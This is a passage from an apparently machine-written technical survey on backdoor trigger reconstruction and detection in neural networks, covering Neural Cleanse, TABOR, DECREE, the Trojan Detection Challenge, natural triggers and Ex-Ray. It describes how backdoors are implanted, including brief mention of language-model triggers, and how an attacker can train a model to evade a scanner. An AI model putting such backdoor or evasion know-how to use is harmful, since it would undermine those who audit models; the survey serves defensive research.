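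There is less support for the explanation that the network learned the trigger imperfectly. If the network had learned a slightly different pattern and the search had found it, the reconstructed trigger should activate the backdoor neurons at least as strongly as the implanted one, but in all six models it activates them less. This doesn't rule out imperfect learning, because the search optimizes for a label and not for high activation, and choosing neurons by their response to the implanted trigger would favour that trigger. Pruning also doesn't explain the many non-white pixels in the reconstructions for colour images, because the penalty applies to the mask and not to the colours. Either the network learned the colour only loosely, or nothing in the search corrected it once the pattern worked.

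Neither explanation accounts for the position of the reconstructed Trojan Square pattern, since pruning a square leaves part of that square. Wang and colleagues attribute the position to how Trojan Attack ties the trigger to particular neurons. They argue that this has side effects on other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor. Implanted triggers therefore differ in how exclusively they activate the backdoor, and a search that favors small triggers will return the smallest pattern that works, whether or not it is part of the original.

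### TABOR's penalties for wrong reconstructions

*TABOR* (2019) goes further, arguing that Neural Cleanse often returns the wrong pattern altogether. Because a deep network's loss has many local minima, the search finds some pattern for every label of every model. Such a pattern is a false alarm in a clean model, and in a backdoored model it may lead to the wrong label, or to the right label while barely overlapping the implanted trigger.

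The researchers ran the search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier to examine the wrong patterns it produced. Some were very large or scattered over the whole image, and others were compact but covered the sign itself. Even a correct reconstruction could extend well beyond the edges of the implanted trigger. Their method, also called TABOR, adds a penalty to the Neural Cleanse objective for each of these faults.

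The penalty for large patterns adds up the mask's entries and their squares, and does the same for any colour left outside the mask. The penalty for scattered patterns adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries, so a solid patch costs less than the same number of separate dots. The other two penalties use the classifier *f* itself:

$$R_3=\lambda_5\,\ell\big(y, f((1-m)\cdot x)\big),\qquad R_4=\lambda_6\,\ell\big(y_t, f(m\cdot\Delta)\big)$$

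$R_3$ blanks out the masked area and checks whether the classifier still gives the image its true label *y*, which it will not do if the pattern covered the sign. $R_4$ is meant to remove pixels that contribute nothing to the misclassification. It gives the classifier the pattern alone and checks whether this produces the target label $y_t$. TABOR also replaces the mask norm in the outlier test with a score that combines the pattern's size and smoothness with how well it passes these checks.

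The penalties reflect assumptions about what a trigger looks like. *TABOR* considers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, on the grounds that an attacker would avoid covering the main object. $R_3$ would penalize a trigger in the middle of a sign even if an attacker had planted it there.

The researchers tested both methods on 20 backdoored classifiers of traffic signs and 20 of larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The triggers were plain squares or the Firefox logo, in five sizes and different corners. They scored each reconstruction by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. The shifted square described earlier has an F1 of 0.5. On the traffic signs, the average F1 was 0.45 for Neural Cleanse and 0.64 for TABOR. On ImageNet, it was 0.08 for Neural Cleanse and 0.42 for TABOR, with a score of zero for the three Neural Cleanse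 patterns that missed the trigger entirely.

Neural Cleanse produced a pattern much smaller than the trigger in one case and much larger in another. For a black 20-by-20 square on ImageNet, the pattern lay entirely inside the square but covered only 7% of it. For a white 6-by-6 square on the traffic signs, the pattern covered 75% of the square, but only 19% of the pattern lay there, so it was about four times as large as the trigger. The larger pattern, which pruning cannot explain, probably arose because the search stopped at a local minimum before removing the unnecessary pixels. Tao and colleagues later traced the same problem to the stamping formula.

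TABOR reconstructed squares much better than logos, with an average F1 on ImageNet of 0.64 for squares and 0.21 for the Firefox logo. The researchers nevertheless report that TABOR correctly identified every backdoored model, including one whose reconstructed logo had an F1 of 0.018. Both methods also reconstructed the trigger poorly in a model poisoned with Trojan Attack, consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding. When two triggers led to the same label, each method recovered only one of them.

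These scores come from the developers of the method that did better, and they judge Neural Cleanse far more harshly as a detector than Wang and colleagues do. The low fidelity on ImageNet is less surprising, because pruning had already removed most of the square from the trigger reconstructed for the PubFig model, which also takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Triggers for image encoders

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and other developers build classifiers on top of the encoder. The encoder has no labels of its own, so a scanner cannot try each label in turn. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called DECREE that instead uses the similarity between the embeddings of pictures with the trigger. These embeddings are similar because the attacker trains the encoder to give every such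 picture nearly the same embedding as a chosen target, such as a photograph of a truck.

Feng and colleagues compared image embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Stamping the trigger on random pictures raised the average similarity between their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask and pattern that push the average similarity above 0.99, and reports a backdoor if the resulting trigger covers less than 10% of the image. It detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

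The implanted trigger in these tests was a white square in the bottom right corner. The patterns that DECREE found in backdoored encoders clustered towards that corner, whereas those from clean encoders spread over the whole image. They were much smaller than the square, especially when the square was large:

| Implanted square (in a 32-by-32 image) | Share of the image it covers | Share covered by the reconstruction |
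|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 7 by 7 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 by 10 | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| 12 by 12 | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| 14 by 14 | 19.1% | 4.9% |

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. But DECREE also minimizes the size of the mask, and this pruning would produce the same numbers even if the encoder had learned the whole trigger. Whatever the cause, the mismatch helps DECREE detect backdoors. If it had reproduced the two largest squares exactly, they would have exceeded the 10% threshold and DECREE would have classified both encoders as clean.

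An auditor can't infer the size of the original trigger from the size of the reconstruction. When Feng and colleagues changed the trigger's colour from white to green, the reconstruction grew from 3.7% of the image to 8.2%. The reconstruction shrank to 1.6% when they gave the trigger a random texture. Their results support their statement that detection does not require reconstructing the injected trigger exactly.

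### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The clearest comparison between detecting a backdoor and recovering its trigger comes from a public competition with separate prizes for each, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). The organizers trained thousands of networks on digits, traffic signs and two sets of small photographs. In one track, entrants had to identify which networks had backdoors. In another, they received only backdoored networks and had to identify the target label. In a third, they had to identify the location and shape of the trigger.

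| Task | Measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | IoU | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The winning team's IoU of 28.4% is slightly lower than that of the 4-by-4 square shifted by two pixels. The second-placed team reached 28.1% and the third only 11.1%. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the winner's masks overlapped the true trigger most of the time, so the low score reflects inaccurate outlines as well as complete misses.

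The near-perfect detection score is weak evidence for trigger inversion, because the winning team, Exness, combined inversion with a method that doesn't reconstruct triggers. For that method, the team calculated simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a regression model on them to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. This worked well on the digit networks and on both sets of photographs, but it depended on 1,000 labeled networks that the organizers supplied.

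The label and location tracks make a fairer comparison. The HRI team won both, using trigger inversion as part of its approach. The runner-up in both, a team from Purdue and Rutgers, combined K-Arm with the search by Tao and colleagues, and scored 96.2% on labels and 28.1% on IoU. Methods built around a search for triggers could therefore identify a backdoor's target label nearly always, but could locate its trigger only roughly. Entrants still had help from 500 training networks in each track, whose labels or masks the organizers disclosed, although the rules forbade teams to train additional backdoored networks.

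The score may be unfair to trigger inversion, since a backdoor may respond to several patterns and the search may have found another valid one. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, but they tried to prevent it by training the networks to behave normally when an image carried an incorrect trigger, so that the implanted mask would be the only right answer. They also fine-tuned the backdoored networks from clean ones and kept the two kinds statistically similar, which made the backdoors harder to find. The challenge may therefore understate how well a search would recover an ordinary trigger made without these precautions.

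### Later measurements of fidelity

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested a gradient-free search on the challenge's networks. It starts from a random patch, proposes a small change to its pixels, shape or position, and keeps the change if the patch becomes more effective. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the patch less effective, to avoid getting stuck. They report higher IoU than all the competition entries. The search maximizes the trigger's success within a size limit, whereas Neural Cleanse shrinks the mask. It also considers only solid patches, the kind of trigger the challenge used.

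They also compared textures, which the competition had not scored. They converted each pattern into a list of 4,096 visual features and calculated the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and implanted triggers. The average was 0.84 for the digit classifiers, but 0.034 for the traffic signs and 0.021 and 0.041 for the two sets of photographs, barely above the average of about 0.01 for random textures. The reconstructed patches nevertheless usually had a higher attack success rate than the originals.

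This weakens the organizers' claim that their training left only one right answer. It also means that a good IoU doesn't guarantee that the pattern inside the mask is right. Popovic and colleagues conclude that poisoning implants a range of triggers with different sizes and textures along with the one the attacker chose. Training against incorrect triggers may have blocked random patches but not patches optimized by a search.

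The synthesized trigger can also correspond to a different object from the implanted one. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) searches a collection of candidates for an object, such as sunglasses or a hat, that matches a reconstructed pattern. It checks the object's position by IoU and compares its type and colour with the attacker's. When the attacker had used several triggers, the correct object was seldom among the method's top five, yet the objects it retrieved fooled the network 88.55% of the time on average. An investigator who used these results to search for people wearing the trigger would probably search for the wrong object.

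In some other kinds of model, how well a synthesized trigger works corresponds more closely to how much it resembles the implanted one. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. On difficult triggers, its inversion method came closer to the implanted pattern than two earlier methods and also had the highest ASR. When the earlier methods failed to recover the trigger, the generator produced largely random output instead of the attacker's picture. For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that methods differ most in fidelity on a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously".

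It is less clear whether closer reconstructions also improve detection. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that they do, because newer attacks hide the trigger among features of the original image, and an imprecise search may return those features instead. Its evidence comes from six combinations of dataset and attack. The two with the largest differences between reconstructed and implanted triggers also had the lowest detection accuracy, 96% and 97%, compared with 98% or 99% for the others. But both used the same attack, SIN, which may be harder to detect as well as harder to reconstruct. Accuracy also varied little, even though the closeness of the reconstructions varied by a factor of about 100.

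Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, propose comparing triggers by their effect on the network's features instead of by their pixels. At a chosen layer, they average the features of clean images and of the same images with the implanted trigger. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives the backdoor direction:

$$d=\frac{\mu^{\text{trig}}-\mu^{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu^{\text{trig}}-\mu^{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

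A candidate that shifts the features along *d* probably uses the same mechanism as the implanted trigger, even if the two look nothing alike, while one that reaches the target label through a different mechanism should align less well with *d*. This comparison goes further than the activation table of Wang and colleagues, which shows how strongly a pattern excites the backdoor neurons but not whether it excites them in the same proportions as the implanted trigger.

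Abad and colleagues found that changes optimized only to produce the target label could also align with the backdoor direction *d*. However, they computed each change for a single image, so the changes are closer to adversarial examples than to a trigger that works on every image. The direction also raises the target label's score, so a pattern that only resembles the target class might align with it somewhat. Interpreting a reconstructed trigger's alignment would therefore require knowing how strongly ordinary images of the target class align with *d*.

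## Small triggers in models nobody poisoned

A pattern that resembles the target class can work as a trigger even in a model nobody has poisoned. Training strengthens whatever features predict each label, and a classifier seldom learns from ordinary photographs to ignore such a feature when it appears in a picture of something else. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Ex-Ray*, made a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When they placed it in the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, a clean, publicly available ImageNet classifier labelled 78% of them as juncos.

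*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) describes two similar cases. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. Adding antlers makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, more likely to answer "deer". Such features help a classifier on ordinary images, where antlers nearly always belong to a deer, but they can mislead it when someone pastes antlers onto a picture of a plane.

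Natural triggers are closely related to universal adversarial perturbations, which also fool normally trained models on many images. A universal perturbation changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, so that people don't notice it, and it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A natural trigger makes the model give one particular label, but it can be plainly visible, and it can be a transformation such as a photo filter, which changes each image differently. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that leads to one label, so it finds natural triggers as readily as implanted ones.

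### Natural counterparts of implanted triggers

Tao and colleagues, who found the "tomatoes" trigger for film reviews, ran the broadest survey of natural triggers. They downloaded 56 ordinary models and searched them for natural triggers of the same kinds as those used in 20 published backdoor attacks. The models were 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text classifiers, and two models that analyse computer programs. All 56 had at least one natural trigger.

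Tao and colleagues define a model as having a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single transformation sends most inputs to a target label without changing what a person would see in them. This definition does not mention poisoning. Since no formula captures what a person would see, the search limits the size of the change. Size means the number of altered pixels for a patch, and the change in features computed by a separate network for a photo filter. A penalty rises steeply as the change approaches the limit. They accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the implanted trigger of the same kind.

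The table gives their results for triggers meant to work on every image. They tried five or six target labels in each of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, recorded the highest attack success rate (ASR) for each classifier, and averaged these rates.

| Kind of trigger | What it does to the image | Average ASR in clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a few pixels with a fixed pattern | 88.3% |
| Dynamic patch | Varies the pattern and its place from image to image | 83.6% |
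| Input-aware | Changes a limited number of pixels, chosen for each image | 57.7% |
| Composite | Replaces half the image with half of another | 99.95% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Bends the image slightly | 31.5% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise that encodes a string | 95.5% |
| Blend | Overlays a translucent pattern | 86.4% |
| Reflection | Adds a second image, as if reflected in glass | 79.7% |
| Stripes (SIG) | Adds a regular wave of light and dark | 68.7% |
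| Photo filter | Changes the colours throughout | 68.0% |
| Style (DFST) | Gives the scene the look of a sunrise | 89.8% |

Warping is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers of this kind don't occur, although warping's ASR of 31.5% is above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. They attribute this to the attack teaching a network a very specific twisting of lines that real photographs don't contain. A warp that works reliably would therefore be better evidence of poisoning than a patch that does. The composite result is weak evidence of hidden weaknesses, since an image that contains half a picture of a plane can reasonably be classified as a plane.

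The table reports each classifier's most vulnerable label, so a typical label would probably have lower figures. But an auditor who scans every label for the one that stands out is also looking for the most vulnerable label.

Natural triggers can be smaller than implanted ones. The patch implanted in one poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image, or about 48 by 48 pixels. Tao and colleagues found a natural patch in a clean VGG16 model that covered 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels. With this patch added, the model assigned the target label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. Tao and colleagues also looked for triggers that alter an image's fine detail by changing its high frequencies, a method none of the 20 attacks used. These triggers worked on 89.4% of inputs on average across 20 models, and looked like raindrops or ripples on water.

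Tao and colleagues also found small triggers for all 14 text classifiers, ten that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and four that sorted news articles into four topics. For each classifier, at most ten words changed the label of more than 80% of inputs. A single word changed the label of 84.8% of reviews in one model, and four words did so for more than 94% of reviews in three others. For the news classifiers, two to six words gave an ASR above 90%. Adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" to a negative review changed its label to positive, as one might expect from a model that has learned which words critics use for films they like. The trigger "Tomatoes" is less obvious, though one of the two review collections comes from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The two models that analyse programs had triggers of five instructions with an ASR above 80%.

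The survey found 315 natural triggers, while the best existing scanner found 65 in the same models and Neural Cleanse found 24. Those scanners look only for patches, so the gap is mainly due to the new search covering more kinds of triggers. A low count from Neural Cleanse doesn't show that a model is safe. An auditor who replaces it with a more general search will find more implanted triggers of unusual kinds, but also more natural ones.

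Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the training data. They computed triggers that fooled three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although one feature-based trigger worked only around half the time on three of the networks. Triggers computed from models of one design family generally worked best within that family. Retraining one model with different settings weakened the triggers somewhat, and smaller training batches cut their success rates by around 20%. None of these changes removed the triggers, which suggests that networks trained on the same images learn many of the same shortcuts. An attacker could therefore find a natural trigger on one model and use it against another they have never seen.

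### Linear regions and the NONE training method

In *Training with More Confidence* (NeurIPS 2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues give a more geometric explanation. They argue that implanted and natural triggers both arise where a network behaves too much like a linear function.

Suppose an image had only three pixels, with brightnesses *x*, *y* and *z*, and the trigger set *z* to a fixed value $z_t$. Stamping the trigger on any image would move it onto the plane $z=z_t$. If the trigger always worked, the classifier would have to give the target label everywhere on that plane. For a trigger with mask *m* and pattern *t*, the stamped images satisfy

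$$Ax=b,\qquad A_{ii}=m_i,\quad b=At$$

where *A* is a matrix with the mask values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Wang, Ding and colleagues prove that if a trigger always works and no other trigger does, exactly one such flat region corresponds to the backdoor. Much of this follows from the stamping formula, since all images with the same opaque patch have the same values in the patched pixels, whatever the model. The more informative part of their argument concerns how a network comes to give an entire flat region one label.

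They attribute it to the activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Its graph bends at zero, and a network needs these bends to form curved boundaries between classes. A neuron whose input is positive for nearly every image acts almost like a linear function. In a network with an implanted backdoor, the neurons that carried the backdoor moved into the positive range only when the trigger was present. The neurons of a clean network did not do so on images with or without the trigger.

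The remedy, called NONE (for "non-linearity"), changes how the model is trained. After a round of training, it finds neurons whose activation is positive for at least 95% of the training examples. For each of these neurons, it separates the activations into an ordinary group and the rest, and deletes training examples that lie far from the ordinary group's average. It then resets these neurons to new initial values and resumes training.

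This worked far better on implanted triggers than on natural ones. Across the poisoned models, the average ASR fell from 93.3% to 1.9%. For natural triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image, the average ASR over four clean networks fell only from 71% to 41%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 3.9 percentage points on average, and by nine points in the worst case.

The difference suggests that linearity is at most part of the cause of natural triggers. The theorem assumes that the trigger always works and that no other trigger has the same effect, and few natural triggers meet both conditions. NONE deletes training examples as well as resetting neurons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from making the network less linear. No training method can entirely remove a trigger such as the tennis ball without making the classifier worse at recognizing tennis balls.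 NONE is also a tool for developers, since an auditor who receives a finished model can't retrain it from the start.

### Testing whether a trigger is natural

Natural triggers caused many false alarms in the second round of TrojAI. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of that round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from implanted ones. The models classified artificial traffic signs, some of them very similar. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner ABS stimulates individual neurons to identify a likely target label, then searches for a trigger. In this model it found a small patch resembling the target sign's symbol and reported a backdoor.

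A stricter size limit would not have solved the problem, because the implanted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. In a separate test, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the same models, but when Xu and colleagues later ran it on 60 clean classifiers of small photographs, it raised no false alarms. This difference probably arises largely because the signs look similar. The TrojAI triggers also had to work on only one class of image, and a pattern that turns one sign into another can be smaller than one that works on every image.

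Some evidence suggests that networks process natural triggers differently from implanted ones. A defence called STRIP blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. An implanted trigger tends to force the target label even after blending. When Tao and colleagues tried STRIP on natural patches in 20 ImageNet models, it missed more than 20% of the triggered images in 17 of them. They suggest that a natural trigger relies on the same features as ordinary images, so the clean image's features can outweigh it.

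*Ex-Ray* uses this idea to test a trigger that another scanner has found. If the trigger makes the model classify images of a victim class *V* as a target class *T*, the test checks whether it does so through the features that normally distinguish *V* from *T*. For example, a patch with a junco's beak makes the model classify a hummingbird as a junco through features of juncos, whereas a purple polygon that makes it mistake one traffic sign for another probably works through features that have little to do with either sign.

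The test divides the network at an inner layer. The first part, *g*, turns an image into features, and the second part, *h*, turns the features into a label. For an image $x_v$ from the victim class and an image $x_t$ from the target class, the test searches for the smallest mask *M* over the features such that

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v)+M\odot g(x_t)\big)=T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_t)+M\odot g(x_v)\big)=V$$

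Copying the selected features from the target image to the victim image must change the label to *T*, and copying them the other way must change it to *V*. The second condition matters because a trigger may work by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In practice, the search finds one mask that works for many pairs of images.

The test computes two such masks. $M_1$ separates ordinary images of *V* from ordinary images of *T*, and $M_2$ separates images of *V* from the same images with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if

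$$\textstyle\sum\min(M_1,M_2)>\beta\,\min\big(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\big)$$

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose $M_1$ selects features 3, 5 and 8, and $M_2$ selects only 3 and 5. The overlap is 2 and the smaller mask also has size 2, so the trigger is natural for any allowed value of β. If $M_2$ selected features 11 and 12 instead, the overlap would be zero. Because the search for masks is partly random, the test also checks whether each mask can do the other's job, and treats the trigger as natural if the exchange changes the labels correctly more than 80% of the time. A model counts as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

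Liu and colleagues applied the test to triggers found by ABS. They set ABS to accept fairly large triggers, so that it would miss few backdoors and raise many false alarms.

| Models | Backdoored models flagged, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 2, photo filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
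| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 3, photo filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, photo filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

The test removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms. In the TrojAI rounds, it also cleared between 15% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had correctly flagged. That trade-off may suit someone screening thousands of mostly clean models, but not someone deciding whether to install one model in a critical system. On the programme's hidden test models, ABS with *Ex-Ray* reached an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.9 in all three rounds, compared with between 0.55 and 0.82 for ABS alone.

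Liu and colleagues examined one example of each kind of error. In the false alarm, the two signs were so similar, even in their central symbols, that a small, arbitrary disturbance changed the model's classification from one to the other. The disturbance did not resemble any feature that separates the classes, so the test classified it as an implanted trigger. In the missed backdoor, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, which looked natural because one of the main differences between the two signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one.

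An attacker can produce that second error deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal activations as ordinary images of the target class. At the strongest attack setting that left the model usable, the scanner still detected the backdoor but also flagged 65% of 20 clean models, presumably because detection required a looser threshold. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%. The experiment used only one backdoored model at each setting, so it shows that the evasion is possible but not how often it would succeed.

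### Whether a backdoor differs from a feature

*Ex-Ray* assumes that an attacker's trigger uses different features from those that normally separate two classes. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence must make some such assumption, because nothing inherently distinguishes a trigger from other features of the data.

They support this with an attack in which they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. This is a backdoor by the usual definition, since someone altered the training data to gain control over the classifier. But the pictures are at least somewhat realistic and all the labels are correct, so someone could have innocently collected a similar set from real photos of cats in hats.

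If the innocent collection and the poisoned one contained exactly the same pictures, training on either would produce the same range of models. Neither testing the finished model nor inspecting the pictures could then reveal which collection was used. The collections would differ only in what somebody intended, which the data don't record. *Ex-Ray* would probably classify the hat as an implanted trigger in both cases, because a hat shares little with the features that distinguish most cats from most dogs. That classification would be wrong for a model trained on the innocent collection, even if the model were identical to a poisoned one.

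Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster among the network's features, but an attacker can prevent this by training the network so that poisoned and clean examples overlap. Others, including Neural Cleanse, assume something about the trigger's shape or size, and the hat violates those assumptions. A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which fails when the attacker leaves the labels correct. The last group assumes that features found in many training examples are enough for good accuracy. These defences can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples will do no harm, but real data contain many rare features that a model needs.

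As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example of a feature changes what the model learns. Let φ be a feature, *S′* a random part of the training set, and Φ(*S′*) the examples in it that contain φ. For an example *z* that contains φ, *f*(*z*; *S′*) is the margin by which a model trained on *S′* favours *z*'s label. Then

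$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\,\big|\,|\Phi(S')|=k,\; z\notin S'\big]$$

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Here $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin after training on exactly *k* examples with the feature, and $s_\phi(k)$ is the feature's strength. A model quickly learns to recognize a rare dog breed from pictures of it, so the breed is a strong feature, while grass and sky are weak ones. A successful backdoor must be strong, because a few poisoned examples have to change the model's answer. To illustrate the measure, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. For detection, they use an approximation that takes less computation, but it still needs the training data, so an auditor who has only the model cannot use it.

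Auditors can still recognize some attacks. If a detector classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, poisoning is a much better explanation than innocent mislabelling. But that judgement depends on knowing how people collect and label pictures of road signs, and Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence needs assumptions of this kind. They demonstrate the problem with examples but do not measure how often real triggers are ambiguous.

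Some researchers reply that a trigger's origin matters less than what someone can do with it. Tao and colleagues compare natural triggers to accidental flaws in ordinary software, which attackers can exploit as easily as planted ones. Khaddaj and colleagues use similar reasoning to support their assumption that the implanted trigger is the strongest feature. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the weaker one first. On this view, an auditor who finds a natural patch with an ASR of 94% has found a serious defect and should report it.

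Liu and colleagues, by contrast, think developers should not be blamed for natural triggers, which they consider inevitable between similar classes. In their view, a buyer can use a model with natural triggers carefully but should reject one with an implanted backdoor as malicious. They suggest that developers publish measurements of how similar a model's classes are, so that buyers know which ones it may confuse.

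These positions are compatible if the auditor reports the defect separately from any accusation. The two kinds of trigger still pose somewhat different risks. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose one that is easy to use, such as a Post-it note, and knows in advance that it works. Someone who wants to exploit a natural trigger must first compute it from the model or a similar one, and accept whatever pattern the search produces.

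Natural triggers also need a different repair from implanted ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images that carried the reconstructed triggers. In the backdoored models, the smallest trigger a search could find grew from 19 to 97 on their measure of size, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. In the clean models, it grew only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. A natural trigger between two classes that look quite different may point to a bias in the training data, which the developer could correct by collecting better examples.

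### How far natural triggers explain false alarms

Reese and colleagues investigated whether natural triggers caused the false alarms in TrojAI. Using each team's best entry, they first listed every clean model that no more than half of the teams had classified correctly. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models, including 36 of 252 in round 5 and 22 of 216 in round 9. The other three rounds had only one or two each. One of them was round 2, where natural triggers had caused so much trouble. Its count may be low because the best entries could handle natural triggers by then.

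They then looked for anything unusual in how these models were trained. For each training setting, they compared the misclassified models with 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size, and noted any setting on which the misclassified models differed more than 95% of the random groups did. In round 4, the only such setting was the strength of adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. Most of the misclassified models had received the strongest version. The same setting stood out in round 5, which concerned the sentiment of product reviews. Half of the misclassified models in that round had also been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

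The link with adversarial training is surprising, because the programme introduced this training in round 3 to push classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues did see a lower false alarm rate in round 3 than in round 2. Tao and colleagues also found some benefit in five ImageNet models adversarially trained at different strengths. At the lower strengths, they could still find small patches with an ASR above 70%. At the highest strength, the patches exceeded the researchers' size limit, but the model's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normal model.

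One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes all models harder to judge. Reese and colleagues report that it also affected how well detectors recognized backdoored models. The statistical evidence is not conclusive. Testing many settings against a 95% threshold will produce some differences by chance. The pattern also did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly judged many models with strong adversarial training. Above all, Reese and colleagues selected these models because detectors misjudged them and did not establish that they contained natural triggers.

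A second experiment searched directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign models from round 11, whose implanted triggers included small polygons on the sign. The researchers optimized patches of three sizes, placed them either on the sign or in the background, and ran each attack five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15% of it, as the implanted polygons did. The optimized patches worked better than black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs, so their effect did not come merely from covering part of the sign.

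Clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable, except that small patches on the sign sometimes had a very high ASR in backdoored models. In many of these cases, the attack had rediscovered the backdoor. When the attack started from a class that had an implanted trigger, 73% of the patches with an ASR above 80% led to the same label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. In one case, a patch on the sign reproduced the effect of a photo filter. Among small patches on a sign that shared neither a starting class nor a target label with an implanted trigger, none had an ASR above 80%, whereas the implanted triggers worked almost every time.

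Reese and colleagues conclude that implanted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural ones did not distort the programme's scores. Tao and colleagues found several natural patches with an ASR above 90%, which seems to conflict with this. But the round 11 models had received adversarial training, and the patches had to stay on a small part of the sign. Tao and colleagues also reported results for the most vulnerable of several target labels. An ASR threshold of 80% might therefore separate implanted from natural triggers in round 11 but fail to do so on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

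Round 11 was also poorly suited to studying false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean models had been wrongly flagged as poisoned by at least half of the teams. The experiment found that natural triggers were weak in models that rarely caused false alarms, so it cannot show whether stronger natural triggers caused the false alarms in rounds that had many.

A third study looked for natural weaknesses without optimizing any pattern. Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on satellite photographs of about 60 kinds of site, such as airports and hospitals, and it reached 67% accuracy. For each kind of site, they split the photographs into two groups by some attribute, such as the hour or the cloud cover, and subtracted one group's error rate from the other's. They divided the difference by its expected random variation to get a z-score, which would rarely fall outside ±2 by chance. For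 military facilities, the score was −14.3 for photographs taken between 8 and 9 a.m. compared with all others, and −15.5 for one band of longitudes.

These scores overstate the certainty somewhat, because the researchers tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the most extreme result. The differences can also be read as causal only if the attributes are independent of each other and of the kind of site, and military bases in one part of the world may look different from those elsewhere. These are weaknesses of the classifier rather than triggers that an inversion method would return, because nobody can paste a longitude onto a photograph. Reese and colleagues proposed checking whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but left this for future work.

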